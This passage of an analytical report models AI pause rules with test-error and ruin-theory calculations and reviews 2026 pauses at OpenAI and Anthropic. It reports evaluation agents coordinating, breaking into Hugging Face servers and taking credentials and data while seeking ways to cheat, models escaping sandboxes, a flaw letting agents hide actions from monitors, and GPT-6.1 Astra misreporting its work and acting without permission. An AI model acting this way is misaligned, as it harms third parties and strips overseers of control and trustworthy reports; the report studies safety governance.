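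One remedy is to repeat the test after each alarm and pause only if the second test also raises an alarm. If the errors are independent, this cuts the chance of a false alarm from 1 percent to 0.01 percent per check, or to about 0.5 percent a year with weekly checks. Repeating the test also slows detection. If each test detects a real crossing 90 percent of the time, both do so 81 percent of the time, and the mean delay with quarterly checks rises from 1.8 to 2.2 months, plus the time that the second test takes. Repetition doesn't help if both alarms have the same cause, such as questions whose answers the model saw in training.

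### Setting the trigger low

A developer can reduce the chance of missing a dangerous system by setting the trigger further below the danger level, but it will also stop more systems that are harmless. The next table assumes that scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. It compares a system exactly at the danger level with one that stays 15 points below it.

| Buffer | Chance that a check misses the system at the danger level | Chance that a check stops the system 15 points below | At least one such stop in a year of quarterly checks |
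|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 5 points | 16% | 2.3% | 9% |
| 10 points | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
| 15 points | 0.1% | 50% | 94% |

If missing a dangerous capability could lead to a catastrophe and an unnecessary pause costs a few weeks' revenue, a low threshold for pausing is well worth it. The choice is harder when pauses are long or when the system also does a lot of good, for example by helping defenders find software flaws.

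A more accurate test reduces both kinds of error. With a buffer of 7.5 points, there is a 6.7 percent chance of missing the dangerous system and the same chance of stopping the harmless one. Halving the standard deviation to 2.5 points lowers both to about 0.1 percent. A developer could do this by averaging four equally accurate tests, but only if their errors were independent.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

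Some developers act before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. OpenAI had only a few days of preliminary results, but it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

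An ordinary rule requires the developer to pause if its best estimate of capability reaches the trigger, while a "cannot rule out" rule requires a pause if the highest plausible estimate does. Suppose the trigger is 60, the model scores 53, and the standard deviation of the error is again 5. To be 95 percent confident, the developer has to allow for a true capability about 8 points above the score, or 61, so it pauses under the second rule. If a better test with half the error also gave 53, the highest plausible value would be 57 and work could continue.

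A "cannot rule out" rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer. A vague or unfinished evaluation lets the developer continue under an ordinary rule but forces a pause under this one, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. An ordinary check would miss a model whose true score is 5 points above the trigger 16 percent of the time, while the stricter check would miss it only 0.4 percent of the time.

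The stricter rule can also save time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days after the first announcement, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If a system past the danger level has the 1 percent monthly hazard of the earlier example, acting 25 days sooner avoids a risk of about 0.8 percent.

Evaluators disagreed about some of the evidence. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of its test suites. A developer that waited for the evaluators to agree might have waited a long time. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, Astra's failures in Irregular's tests matter much less, because solving none of seven challenges is compatible with a true success rate as high as 41 percent.

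The stricter check causes many more unnecessary pauses. A model 10 points below the trigger would fail an ordinary check 2.3 percent of the time and the stricter one 36 percent of the time. Precautions can also affect users after release. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes Nick Mo, head of Ridge Security, who argued that restricting legitimate customers makes cybersecurity harder because openly available models have similar abilities. If he is right about those models, holding back one company's model prevents less harm than the calculation suggests, but the article cites no measurements to support his claim.

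The phrase "cannot rule out" is also vague, because OpenAI's August announcement didn't specify how low the probability of a capability must be for the company to consider it ruled out. Taken literally, the standard would never let anyone release a strong model, since no test can reduce the probability to zero. The choice of evidence also matters. The interval around the middle estimate of Sol's time horizon reached 11,400 hours, so the estimate ruled out almost nothing, and METR based its reassuring conclusion on other evidence. John Strand, who owns another security firm, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. A company could partly answer him by publishing the confidence level it will require and the list of tests before it has any results.

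Even a strict confidence level gives little protection against a danger that the evaluation consistently misses. Developers usually estimate a test's error from how much its results vary. If a model underperformed in the same way every time, its scores would be low and vary little, and the developer would conclude with high confidence that it had ruled out the danger.

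## Risk over many pauses: ruin models

A breach occurs when capability passes the danger level while a system is exposed. A developer that accepts a small chance of a breach each time capability crosses the trigger may face a large chance of at least one over many crossings. Insurers have worked on a similar problem for more than a century, because a company that can pay almost any single claim may still go bankrupt after a run of them. They developed ruin theory to calculate the chance that an insurer ever goes bankrupt.

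### The insurer's problem

The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg set out the basic model in 1903, and Harald Cramér developed it from the 1930s. An insurer starts with reserves u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and each Y is the size of one claim. After t years the reserves are

U(t) = u + ct − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)),

where N(t) is the number of claims so far. Ruin means that U falls below zero at any time.

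To have any chance of avoiding ruin forever, the insurer must collect more in premiums than it pays out on average. *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) writes this condition as c = (1 + θ)λm with θ above zero, where m is the average claim. The surplus rate θ is 0.2 if premiums exceed average payouts by 20 percent. If θ is zero or negative, ruin is certain however large the reserves, because a run of bad years will eventually use them up.

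For an AI developer, the safety margin, which is the distance from current capability up to the danger level, takes the place of an insurer's reserves. Better safeguards widen the margin by raising the danger level, while smooth capability growth narrows it. The rate of widening minus the rate of narrowing is c, and jumps in capability correspond to claims.

The main example has smooth growth of 10 points a year and one jump a year, averaging 5 points. If better safeguards raise the danger level by 16 points a year, c is 6 and θ is 0.2. If they raise it by 20 points, c is 10 and θ is 1. At 15 points a year or less, safety progress does not exceed average capability growth, and θ is zero or negative. Checks are again continuous and error-free, and the calculation applies to monitors, not gates.

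### The chance of ever running out

For exponential jumps, the probability of ruin at any time in the future is

ψ(u) = exp(−θu / ((1 + θ)m)) / (1 + θ).

*Notes on risk theory* (Martin-Löf and Sköllermo, 2011) derives such results by following the new lows of the reserves. At any moment, the chance that the margin will ever fall below its current level is 1/(1 + θ). If it does, the new low is m points deeper on average, and the same chance applies again from there. The number of new lows is therefore random but finite. Their total depth, if there are any, is also exponentially distributed, with a mean of m(1 + θ)/θ, which is 30 points at θ = 0.2 and 10 at θ = 1. Ruin happens if the total exceeds u.

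The table starts from a margin of 17.5 points, which gave a 1 percent chance of a breach at a single crossing in the earlier jump calculations.

| Yearly rise in the danger level | θ | Chance of ever being ruined | Average time to ruin, if it happens | Starting margin needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 0 or below | 100% | – | none is enough |
| 16 points | 0.2 | 46.5% | 19.6 years | 133 points |
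| 17.5 points | 0.5 | 20.8% | 6.7 years | 63 points |
| 20 points | 1 | 8.7% | 2.8 years | 39 points |

The pace of safety progress matters more here than the starting margin. At θ = 0.2, doubling the starting margin to 35 points lowers the chance of ruin from 46.5 to 26 percent, while improving safeguards by 20 points a year instead of 16 lowers it to 8.7 percent. With fast safety progress, most of the remaining risk falls in the first few years, before the margin has grown.

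These figures assume that the developer leaves the growing margin unused. A developer with a comfortable margin may instead use it up, for example by speeding up capability work or removing safeguards that annoy customers. If it never lets the margin exceed 30 points, the chance that a single jump wipes out the whole margin is at least 0.25 percent every year, or at least 22 percent over a century. Ruin is then certain in the long run, even if θ could have been high.

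### Adding the pause

Now suppose the developer pauses capability growth whenever the margin falls below v. The trigger is v points below the danger level, so v is the buffer. Safeguards keep improving during the pause, and the developer resumes once the margin is back to v.

At each crossing, the jump that takes the margin below v also takes it below zero with probability

q = exp(−v/m).

With v = 17.5 and m = 5, q is 3.0 percent. The earlier figure for the same buffer was 1.0 percent because smooth growth caused two thirds of the crossings, and none of those led to a breach. Here safeguards improve faster than smooth growth raises capability, so only a jump can reduce the margin and cause a crossing. After a crossing without a breach, the margin is on average 4.5 points below v. Safeguards that gain 16 points a year restore the margin to v in a little over three months.

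The chance of at least one breach in ten crossings is 1 − (1 − 0.030)^10, or 26 percent. It rises to about half after 23 crossings and 78 percent after 50. A fixed buffer limits the risk of each crossing, but it limits the total risk only if the crossings eventually stop.

Whether they stop depends on θ. Boxma, Mandjes and colleagues (2026), in *Transient Behavior of Threshold-Dependent Ruin and Queueing Models with Phase-Type Jumps*, study an insurer whose premiums and claims change when its reserves fall below a threshold, as they would if it raised prices or restricted its policies. There are three possibilities once a claim takes the reserves below the threshold. The claim may cause ruin by itself, later claims may cause ruin before the reserves recover, or the reserves may return to the threshold, where the problem starts again. A complete pause removes the second possibility because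 no jumps happen during it. For a developer that starts with a margin of v, their general formula then reduces to

lifetime chance of a breach = q / (θ + q).

With pauses, the lifetime risk of a breach is 13.1 percent at θ = 0.2, compared with 46.5 percent without them. At θ = 1, it is 2.9 percent with pauses and 8.7 percent without. If no breach occurs, the developer crosses the trigger 1/θ times on average, which is five times at θ = 0.2 and once at θ = 1. After the last crossing, the margin never returns to the trigger. Pausing also reduces the buffer needed for a given level of risk. At θ = 0.2, a developer that pauses needs a buffer of 31 points to keep its lifetime risk at 1 percent, while one that never pauses needs a starting margin of 133 points.

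If safety progress is slower than average capability growth, pausing with a fixed buffer can delay a breach but cannot prevent one. Boxma and colleagues prove an equivalent result for insurers, who face certain ruin if claims exceed premiums on average while reserves are above the threshold, whatever happens below it. Suppose safeguards gain 12 points a year, so that θ is −0.6. The developer then crosses the trigger about once every two years and spends nearly a fifth of its time paused. It reaches ten crossings, and the 26 percent chance of a breach, in roughly 20 years.

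A pause reduces risk less if jumps only slow down instead of stopping, perhaps because research goes on and its results reach systems already in internal use. The same general formula can include these jumps. If smooth growth stops during a pause but jumps still arrive at half their usual rate, the lifetime chance of a breach at θ = 0.2 rises from 13.1 to 18.2 percent.

### Buffers that grow

A developer can limit the total risk of unlimited pauses by making each buffer larger than the last. If the buffer at the nth crossing is

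v_n = v + 2m ln(n),

the chance of a breach at that crossing is q/n². The sum of 1/n² over all whole numbers is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the chances add up to at most 1.645q. With q at 3.0 percent, the total stays just under 5 percent, however many times the developer pauses.

| Crossing | Buffer | Chance of a breach at that crossing | Chance of any breach so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 17.5 points | 3.0% | 3.0% |
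| 2nd | 24.4 points | 0.75% | 3.7% |
| 10th | 40.5 points | 0.03% | 4.6% |
| 100th | 63.6 points | 0.0003% | 4.9% |

This limit holds even if safety progress is slower than average capability growth. The developer spends more time paused, which slows average capability growth to the pace of safety progress. In the example where safeguards gain 12 points a year, capability would also gain about 12 points a year in the long run.

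The added delay comes mostly in the early pauses. After the first crossing, the developer has to rebuild the margin to 24.4 points instead of 17.5 before it can resume, which adds about five months at 16 points a year. By the tenth crossing, it has to rebuild only about one extra point, which takes less than a month.

The buffer must grow fast enough. If it grew by m ln(n), half as fast, the chance of a breach at the nth crossing would be q/n. Those chances add up without limit, although slowly. The chance of at least one breach would be 8 or 9 percent after ten crossings and about 35 percent after a million. This makes the rule sensitive to errors in m. If the true average jump were 10 points and the developer believed it was 5, its buffers would grow at this slower rate relative to the true m. Its first buffer would also be too small, with a 17 percent chance of a breach, and the chance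 of at least one breach would reach about 41 percent after ten crossings.

A developer would also have to follow the rule when it is least convenient. After ten pauses without harm, the rule would require a larger buffer, even though many people would take the record as evidence that the existing one was already too large.

### What large jumps and clusters change

With exponential jumps, ruin usually follows several losses. At θ = 0.2 and a starting margin of 17.5 points, it comes on average at about the margin's fourth new low, so an attentive developer would have seen the margin shrinking. With heavy-tailed jumps, a single very large jump usually causes ruin. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) calls this the principle of a single big jump, and gives car insurance as an example where actuaries model claims with a heavy-tailed distribution.

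*Multivariate Subexponential Distributions and Their Applications* (Samorodnitsky and Sun, 2015) states the standard result that, for large starting reserves u, the probability of ruin is approximately 1/θ times the tail of the integrated tail distribution. That tail is the area under P(Y > y) beyond u, divided by the average claim. For the heavy-tailed jumps used earlier, with P(Y > y) = (1 + y/5)^−2, it equals 1/(1 + u/5), so doubling a large margin only halves the risk. At θ = 1, a developer without pauses would need a starting margin of more than 500 points for a 1 percent lifetime risk, compared with 39 points for exponential jumps.

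The next table compares the three kinds of jump from the earlier calculations, each averaging 5 points. The starting margin and the buffer are both 17.5 points.

| Chance of a breach | Exponential jumps | Routine jumps and breakthroughs | Heavy-tailed jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one crossing | 3% | 22% | 22% |
| Ever, θ = 0.2, no pauses | 46% | 60% | 61% |
| Ever, θ = 0.2, with pauses | 13% | 52% | 53% |
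| Ever, θ = 1, no pauses | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Ever, θ = 1, with pauses | 3% | 18% | 18% |

Pauses cut the lifetime risk by more than two thirds if jump sizes are exponentially distributed, but by less than a sixth if they are heavy-tailed. The developer rebuilds the buffer during each pause, which keeps moderate losses from accumulating but can't help against a single jump that uses up the whole buffer.

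Logarithmic buffers also fail when jumps are heavy-tailed. If the buffer grows by 2m ln(n), the chance of a breach at the tenth crossing is still 11 percent, and the chance of at least one breach in the first ten is 78 percent. To keep the total below 5 percent by the same method, the buffer would have to grow roughly with n², from about 160 points at the first crossing to 650 at the second and more than 16,000 at the tenth. But if no jump could exceed 50 points, a fixed buffer of 50 would prevent every breach, however often the developer paused.

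The risk also rises if jumps arrive in clusters. *Iterated Poisson Processes for Catastrophic Risk Modeling in Ruin Theory* (Hu, Rachev and colleagues, 2025) replaces the insurer's independent claims with groups that arrive together, as claims do after a catastrophe. It models the groups by using one random process to set the time in another, and derives exact formulas for a quantity from which the ruin probability can be calculated. The method allows several layers of these processes, and *Ruin theory incorporating MIPP-type jumps* (2026) finds that the ruin probability depends on the number of layers as well as on the reserves, premiums and claim sizes.

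For a simpler example of clustering, suppose jumps come in simultaneous groups, half of them containing one jump, a quarter two, an eighth three, and so on. The average group has two jumps, so average growth is unchanged if groups arrive half as often as single jumps did. A group's total size is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 points, so a 17.5-point buffer fails at 17 percent of crossings instead of 3 percent. Over ten crossings, the chance of a breach rises from 26 percent to 85 percent.

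### From threshold crossings to losses

Ruin in this model means the margin is gone, not that anyone has come to harm. Perrier also proposes a way to connect the two. He claims that the chance of a very large loss is effectively the same as the chance that some input, such as training compute, crosses a critical value. If this were true, a developer could estimate the risk of extreme losses from the chance of a crossing alone.

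One part of the claim is true by definition. Perrier defines the loss as zero below the critical value, so a large loss can happen only after a crossing, and the probability of a large loss can't exceed the probability of a crossing. Under the pause rule, a 13.1 percent lifetime chance of a breach therefore caps the chance of catastrophe at 13.1 percent, as long as systems below the danger level are completely harmless.

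The theorem assumes the stronger claim, that the two probabilities nearly coincide. Specifically, it assumes that the loss exceeds y exactly as often as the input passes the critical value by more than a small amount, which shrinks to zero as y grows. Taken literally, this assumption implies that the chance of a loss above y never falls below a fixed positive number, however large y becomes, which is impossible for a finite loss.

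The proof seems to have an inequality backwards. Given the earlier assumption that losses become arbitrarily large just above the critical value, the condition for a loss above y should be that the input has passed that value by *less* than the small amount. Suppose the chance of crossing is 10 percent, the distance past the critical value is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, and the loss is one divided by that distance. The chance of a loss above 100 is then about 0.1 percent, a hundredth of the chance of crossing.

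This corrected version does produce a heavy tail, since a loss ten times larger is about ten times less likely. But in this version the danger is greatest just past the threshold and lessens as the input grows further. A developer would expect the reverse for most dangerous capabilities.

If the loss instead grows with the distance past the threshold, as in the note's worked example, its tail depends on how far the input is likely to go. With the same 10 percent chance of crossing and a loss equal to the distance, a loss above 5 has a probability of 0.07 percent, and one above 100 is practically impossible. Perrier gets a heavy tail in this case by assuming a suitable distribution for the input. To use the result, a developer would therefore need evidence about both the input and how harm grows with it.

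### Where the insurance analogy fails

Insurers can estimate θ because they have many claims and the risks change slowly. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo cite the slow change as a reason to expect past losses to help predict future ones. An insurer with 10,000 claims a year, exponentially distributed in size, could estimate its average yearly claims to within about 1.4 percent after one year.

A developer with one jump a year would need 50 years of records to estimate its average yearly loss from jumps to within one point, even if nothing changed in that time. That one-point margin is a standard error, so the true value would lie outside it about a third of the time. At θ = 0.2, safety progress and average capability growth differ by only one point a year, so the developer could not tell from its own records whether its lifetime risk was 46.5 percent or 100 percent.

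The developer has no record of the catastrophes it wants to prevent, so it cannot check where the danger level is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast this with drug safety. A regulator may not know how likely a new drug is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is. With frontier AI, analysts may not have thought of the event whose probability they should estimate. Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. A developer makes this mistake if it sets its buffer to the largest jump it has seen.

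They propose to replace the missing insurance claims with hypothetical ones. Their precedent is a United States programme for terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an attack that had never happened, a car bomb that would spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. For AI, one group would write equally detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. These estimates would go into a jump-diffusion model much like the one used here, except that its jumps are losses rather than gains in capability.

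This could uncover dangers that a developer overlooked, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that working through an implausible story in detail may also calm exaggerated fears. But their mathematical results assume that people record every imagined event in enough detail for others to value it, and nobody can check the underwriters' probabilities until an event happens. Invented scenarios can help a developer choose stress tests for its buffer, but they are much weaker support for a precise figure such as θ.

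A more basic difficulty is that capability and safety are measured in different units. An insurer can subtract claims from premiums because both are in the same currency. A developer might measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, and safety by the share of harmful requests that its filters block or the hours an expert needs to get around them. There is no agreed rule for calculating how much the safe task length rises when the filters improve. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Guha and others, which found that machine learning has no agreed standards for quantifying properties such as catastrophic risk. In the worked example, the 16-point annual rise in the danger level is an assumption. A real developer would have to judge, for each danger, how much more capable a model could be before its improved safeguards failed.

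Safety progress is also less dependable than premium income. Someone may find a way around a filter that has worked for a year, and the danger level would fall in a day without any change in the model. In a ruin model, such a failure is another kind of claim. Suppose these failures happen once every five years and lower the danger level by 5 points on average, with the same exponential distribution as the jumps. Average yearly losses rise from 5 points to 6. At θ = 0.2, this uses up the whole surplus and makes ruin certain without pauses. With pauses, ruin is still certain as long as the buffer stays fixed. For a developer that began with θ = 1, lifetime risk without pauses would rise from 8.7 to 14.8 percent.

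*Ruin theory incorporating MIPP-type jumps* notes that insurers have to hold enough surplus to keep their probability of ruin below set limits. A supervisor can compare an insurer's estimate of that probability with its claims record, but an AI regulator that set a similar limit would have little to compare a developer's estimate with. The regulator could still ask how sure the developer was that θ was above zero. If there is a 10 percent chance that safety progress will permanently lag behind average capability growth, the lifetime chance of a breach is at least 10 percent for any fixed buffer, unless jumps have a maximum size and the buffer exceeds it.

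## What a pause stops, and the pauses of 2026

The ruin model treats a pause as a complete stop to capability growth, and the exposure calculations assume that a pause ends all use of the system. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 each stopped only some activities, and most followed an incident rather than a test result that reached a trigger level.

### What continues during a pause

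A developer can separately pause public release, internal use, training, and tests that give the model tools such as code execution or web browsing.

A pause on release keeps outsiders from misusing the new model through the company's products. It does not reduce exposure inside the company, where employees and agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, can keep using the new model. Older models usually stay on sale too. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that when Anthropic postponed work on its next model in November, the models it already offered were unaffected.

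If the developer also stops internal use, the model can no longer do damage from inside the company's systems, but a thief could still copy its stored weights. When OpenAI shut down a research model in July, it moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report on the episode shows how hard it is to be sure that a shutdown is complete. Staff reported on 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, but six days later they found another version and shut it down.

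A pause cannot stop the use of copies outside the company. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model and training it further.

Most training pauses stop only one kind of training. A company that delays pretraining can still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning (RL), a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success. DeepSeek's R1 showed how much post-training can add to an existing base model. Researchers can also look for better algorithms in small experiments while large runs are on hold. The large runs benefit from what was learned during the pause when they resume, so some of the capability growth that the pause prevented may arrive in a single step.

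Pausing tests in which a model can use tools removes the risk that the model escapes from a test, but the developer loses its best measurements. The developer can't check whether the model has passed a threshold, or whether a new safeguard works, without running the model in realistic conditions.

### The Hugging Face breach

Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability to attack software, so it ran them without the cyber safeguards it uses in its products. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

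Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

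According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator control of a connected group of machines. They obtained passwords and keys for Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

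The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had incomplete records. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, and described those tools as often unreliable. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore approximate. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the dates of its alerts and shutdowns come only from the company.

A gate before release could not have prevented this, because the research model was not on its way to release and the harm happened during the evaluation. Some of the conditions that made the test informative also made it dangerous. The agents had few safeguards, a great deal of time to reason, and some tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents broke into other systems looking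 for a way to cheat, but OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Tests under those conditions would be much safer, but they would give a poorer estimate of what someone could do with stolen weights, since a thief wouldn't have to use OpenAI's instructions.

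The breach also weakens the case for very frequent tests. In the running example, switching from quarterly to weekly checks lowers the chance that a crossing of the trigger leads to catastrophe from about 0.2 to 0.05 percent. If crossings happen once every two years, the developer runs 96 additional tests per crossing. The gain would disappear if each extra test had a roughly 1 in 60,000 chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Nobody knows the real risk per test, and it might be far lower than that for a well-isolated test. But a developer that tests dangerous models more often also has to contain them better.

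### Was the response late?

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the evaluation that later produced the breach, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service, and they repaired it. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

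Another alert on 19 July started the investigation that ended the tests. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI linked its agents to it and began containing them. The response lag was 23 days from the 27 June alert. From the 19 July alert, it was about a day for the evaluation and ten days for the last version of the research model.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before resigning, argues more broadly that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The order of events supports his argument in this case, because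 OpenAI repaired each weakness it found in the shared service and resumed testing before it understood why the agents had attacked it.

OpenAI has since set a much shorter limit for its response. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitors meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI describes people carrying out the pause, although Fortune (2026) describes it as automatic. The new limit would have mattered on 27 June only if the alert had counted as serious enough to trigger it. A stop control can also fail, as Robinson says one did in a later incident.

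### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

The pause of GPT-6 Astra came closest to the rule as METR first proposed it, because it followed a test of a dangerous capability.

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and announced a partial pause the next day. It could continue internal work on Astra that met the stricter security requirements, with monitors watching the model whenever it used tools. OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Customers lost no existing access because Astra was not yet on sale.

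On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Safety research workloads were to move first.

OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down. But it wrote of the two-week pause in the past tense, so the pause probably began by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The breach is the more likely cause. OpenAI later said that the pause followed the breach and was time to harden its training systems.

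The largest run restarted on 28 August. It was training future versions of Astra, not the version customers were about to receive. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September it announced in one post that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

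During those 27 days, the evidence that Astra was dangerous became stronger. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that its protections had improved enough. In terms of the buffer, OpenAI raised the danger level until Astra was below it.

Some of the protections were new. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended its monitoring to training and test runs that it had previously left out as less risky. This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the model. At launch, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

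It is harder to tell how much Astra itself changed. When OpenAI tried to get around each model's restrictions on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time and Sol 59 percent. If attempts are independent, someone who tries five times would get past Astra's refusals at least once 36 percent of the time, and past Sol's 93 percent of the time. The requests would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters. OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model had the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

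These results compare Astra with an older model, and OpenAI published no comparison with Astra as it stood on 7 August. OpenAI credited the improvement to several long-running projects, some of which began with pretraining, so Astra may already have been better than Sol before the pause. The clean result in the traps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in other simulations Astra often mentioned that it was being evaluated.

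OpenAI also had a commercial reason to finish quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that it was courting customers who wanted AI to defend their networks, and that it regarded those sales as a critical source of revenue. The limit on access shows that OpenAI did not simply give way to that pressure, but it still decided when the safeguards were sufficient while standing to earn money from those sales.

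### Pauses over how models behaved

Astra's evaluators asked what the model could do. In several other cases, a developer paused because of what a model had actually done.

OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work towards a goal for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment they run in. According to OpenAI's post, this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Its persistence made it useful for long tasks but also better at finding weaknesses in its surroundings.

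Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks during the summer, after its models had breached outside organisations in misconfigured cyber tests. It explained these pauses at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and ends the task. Fortune reports that the company cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

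OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says that some agents used previously unknown flaws and faulty settings to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The tests therefore created some of the same exposure as the work OpenAI had paused, although this time people were deliberately looking for escapes. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors.

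That pause ended after 11 days, on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have allowed agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

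While that pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model behaves as people intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zvi quotes the interview and welcomes the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

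The gate worked here, since OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model. But the decision covered only this release. OpenAI hoped to do more RL training on the same base model and build later versions of GPT-6 from it, so the capability remained in the company. A gate that measured only capability might have let GPT-6.1 Astra through, because the reported problem was its behaviour.

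### Anthropic's release hold and training delay

Anthropic announced two more pauses on 30 November. Scripps News reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, and had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Anthropic could have done either without the other, since the release pause withholds finished models from the public and the training pause delays the creation of a stronger one.

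Unlike any of the release pauses, a delay before training means that nobody can steal or misuse the new model's weights, and the model can't escape during a test, because it doesn't exist yet. The company can use the time to improve its defences before it has a more dangerous model to protect. Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect weights and moving staff from building models to safety work. It had already moved dozens and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

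Dario Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the training delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. The decision resembles a gate before training, but he did not state the required standard as a test result that outsiders could check.

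Rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought them overblown, so they are poor grounds for doubting Amodei's explanation.

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he promised to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, so investors did not seem worried by the cost, though a single day's price can move for many reasons.

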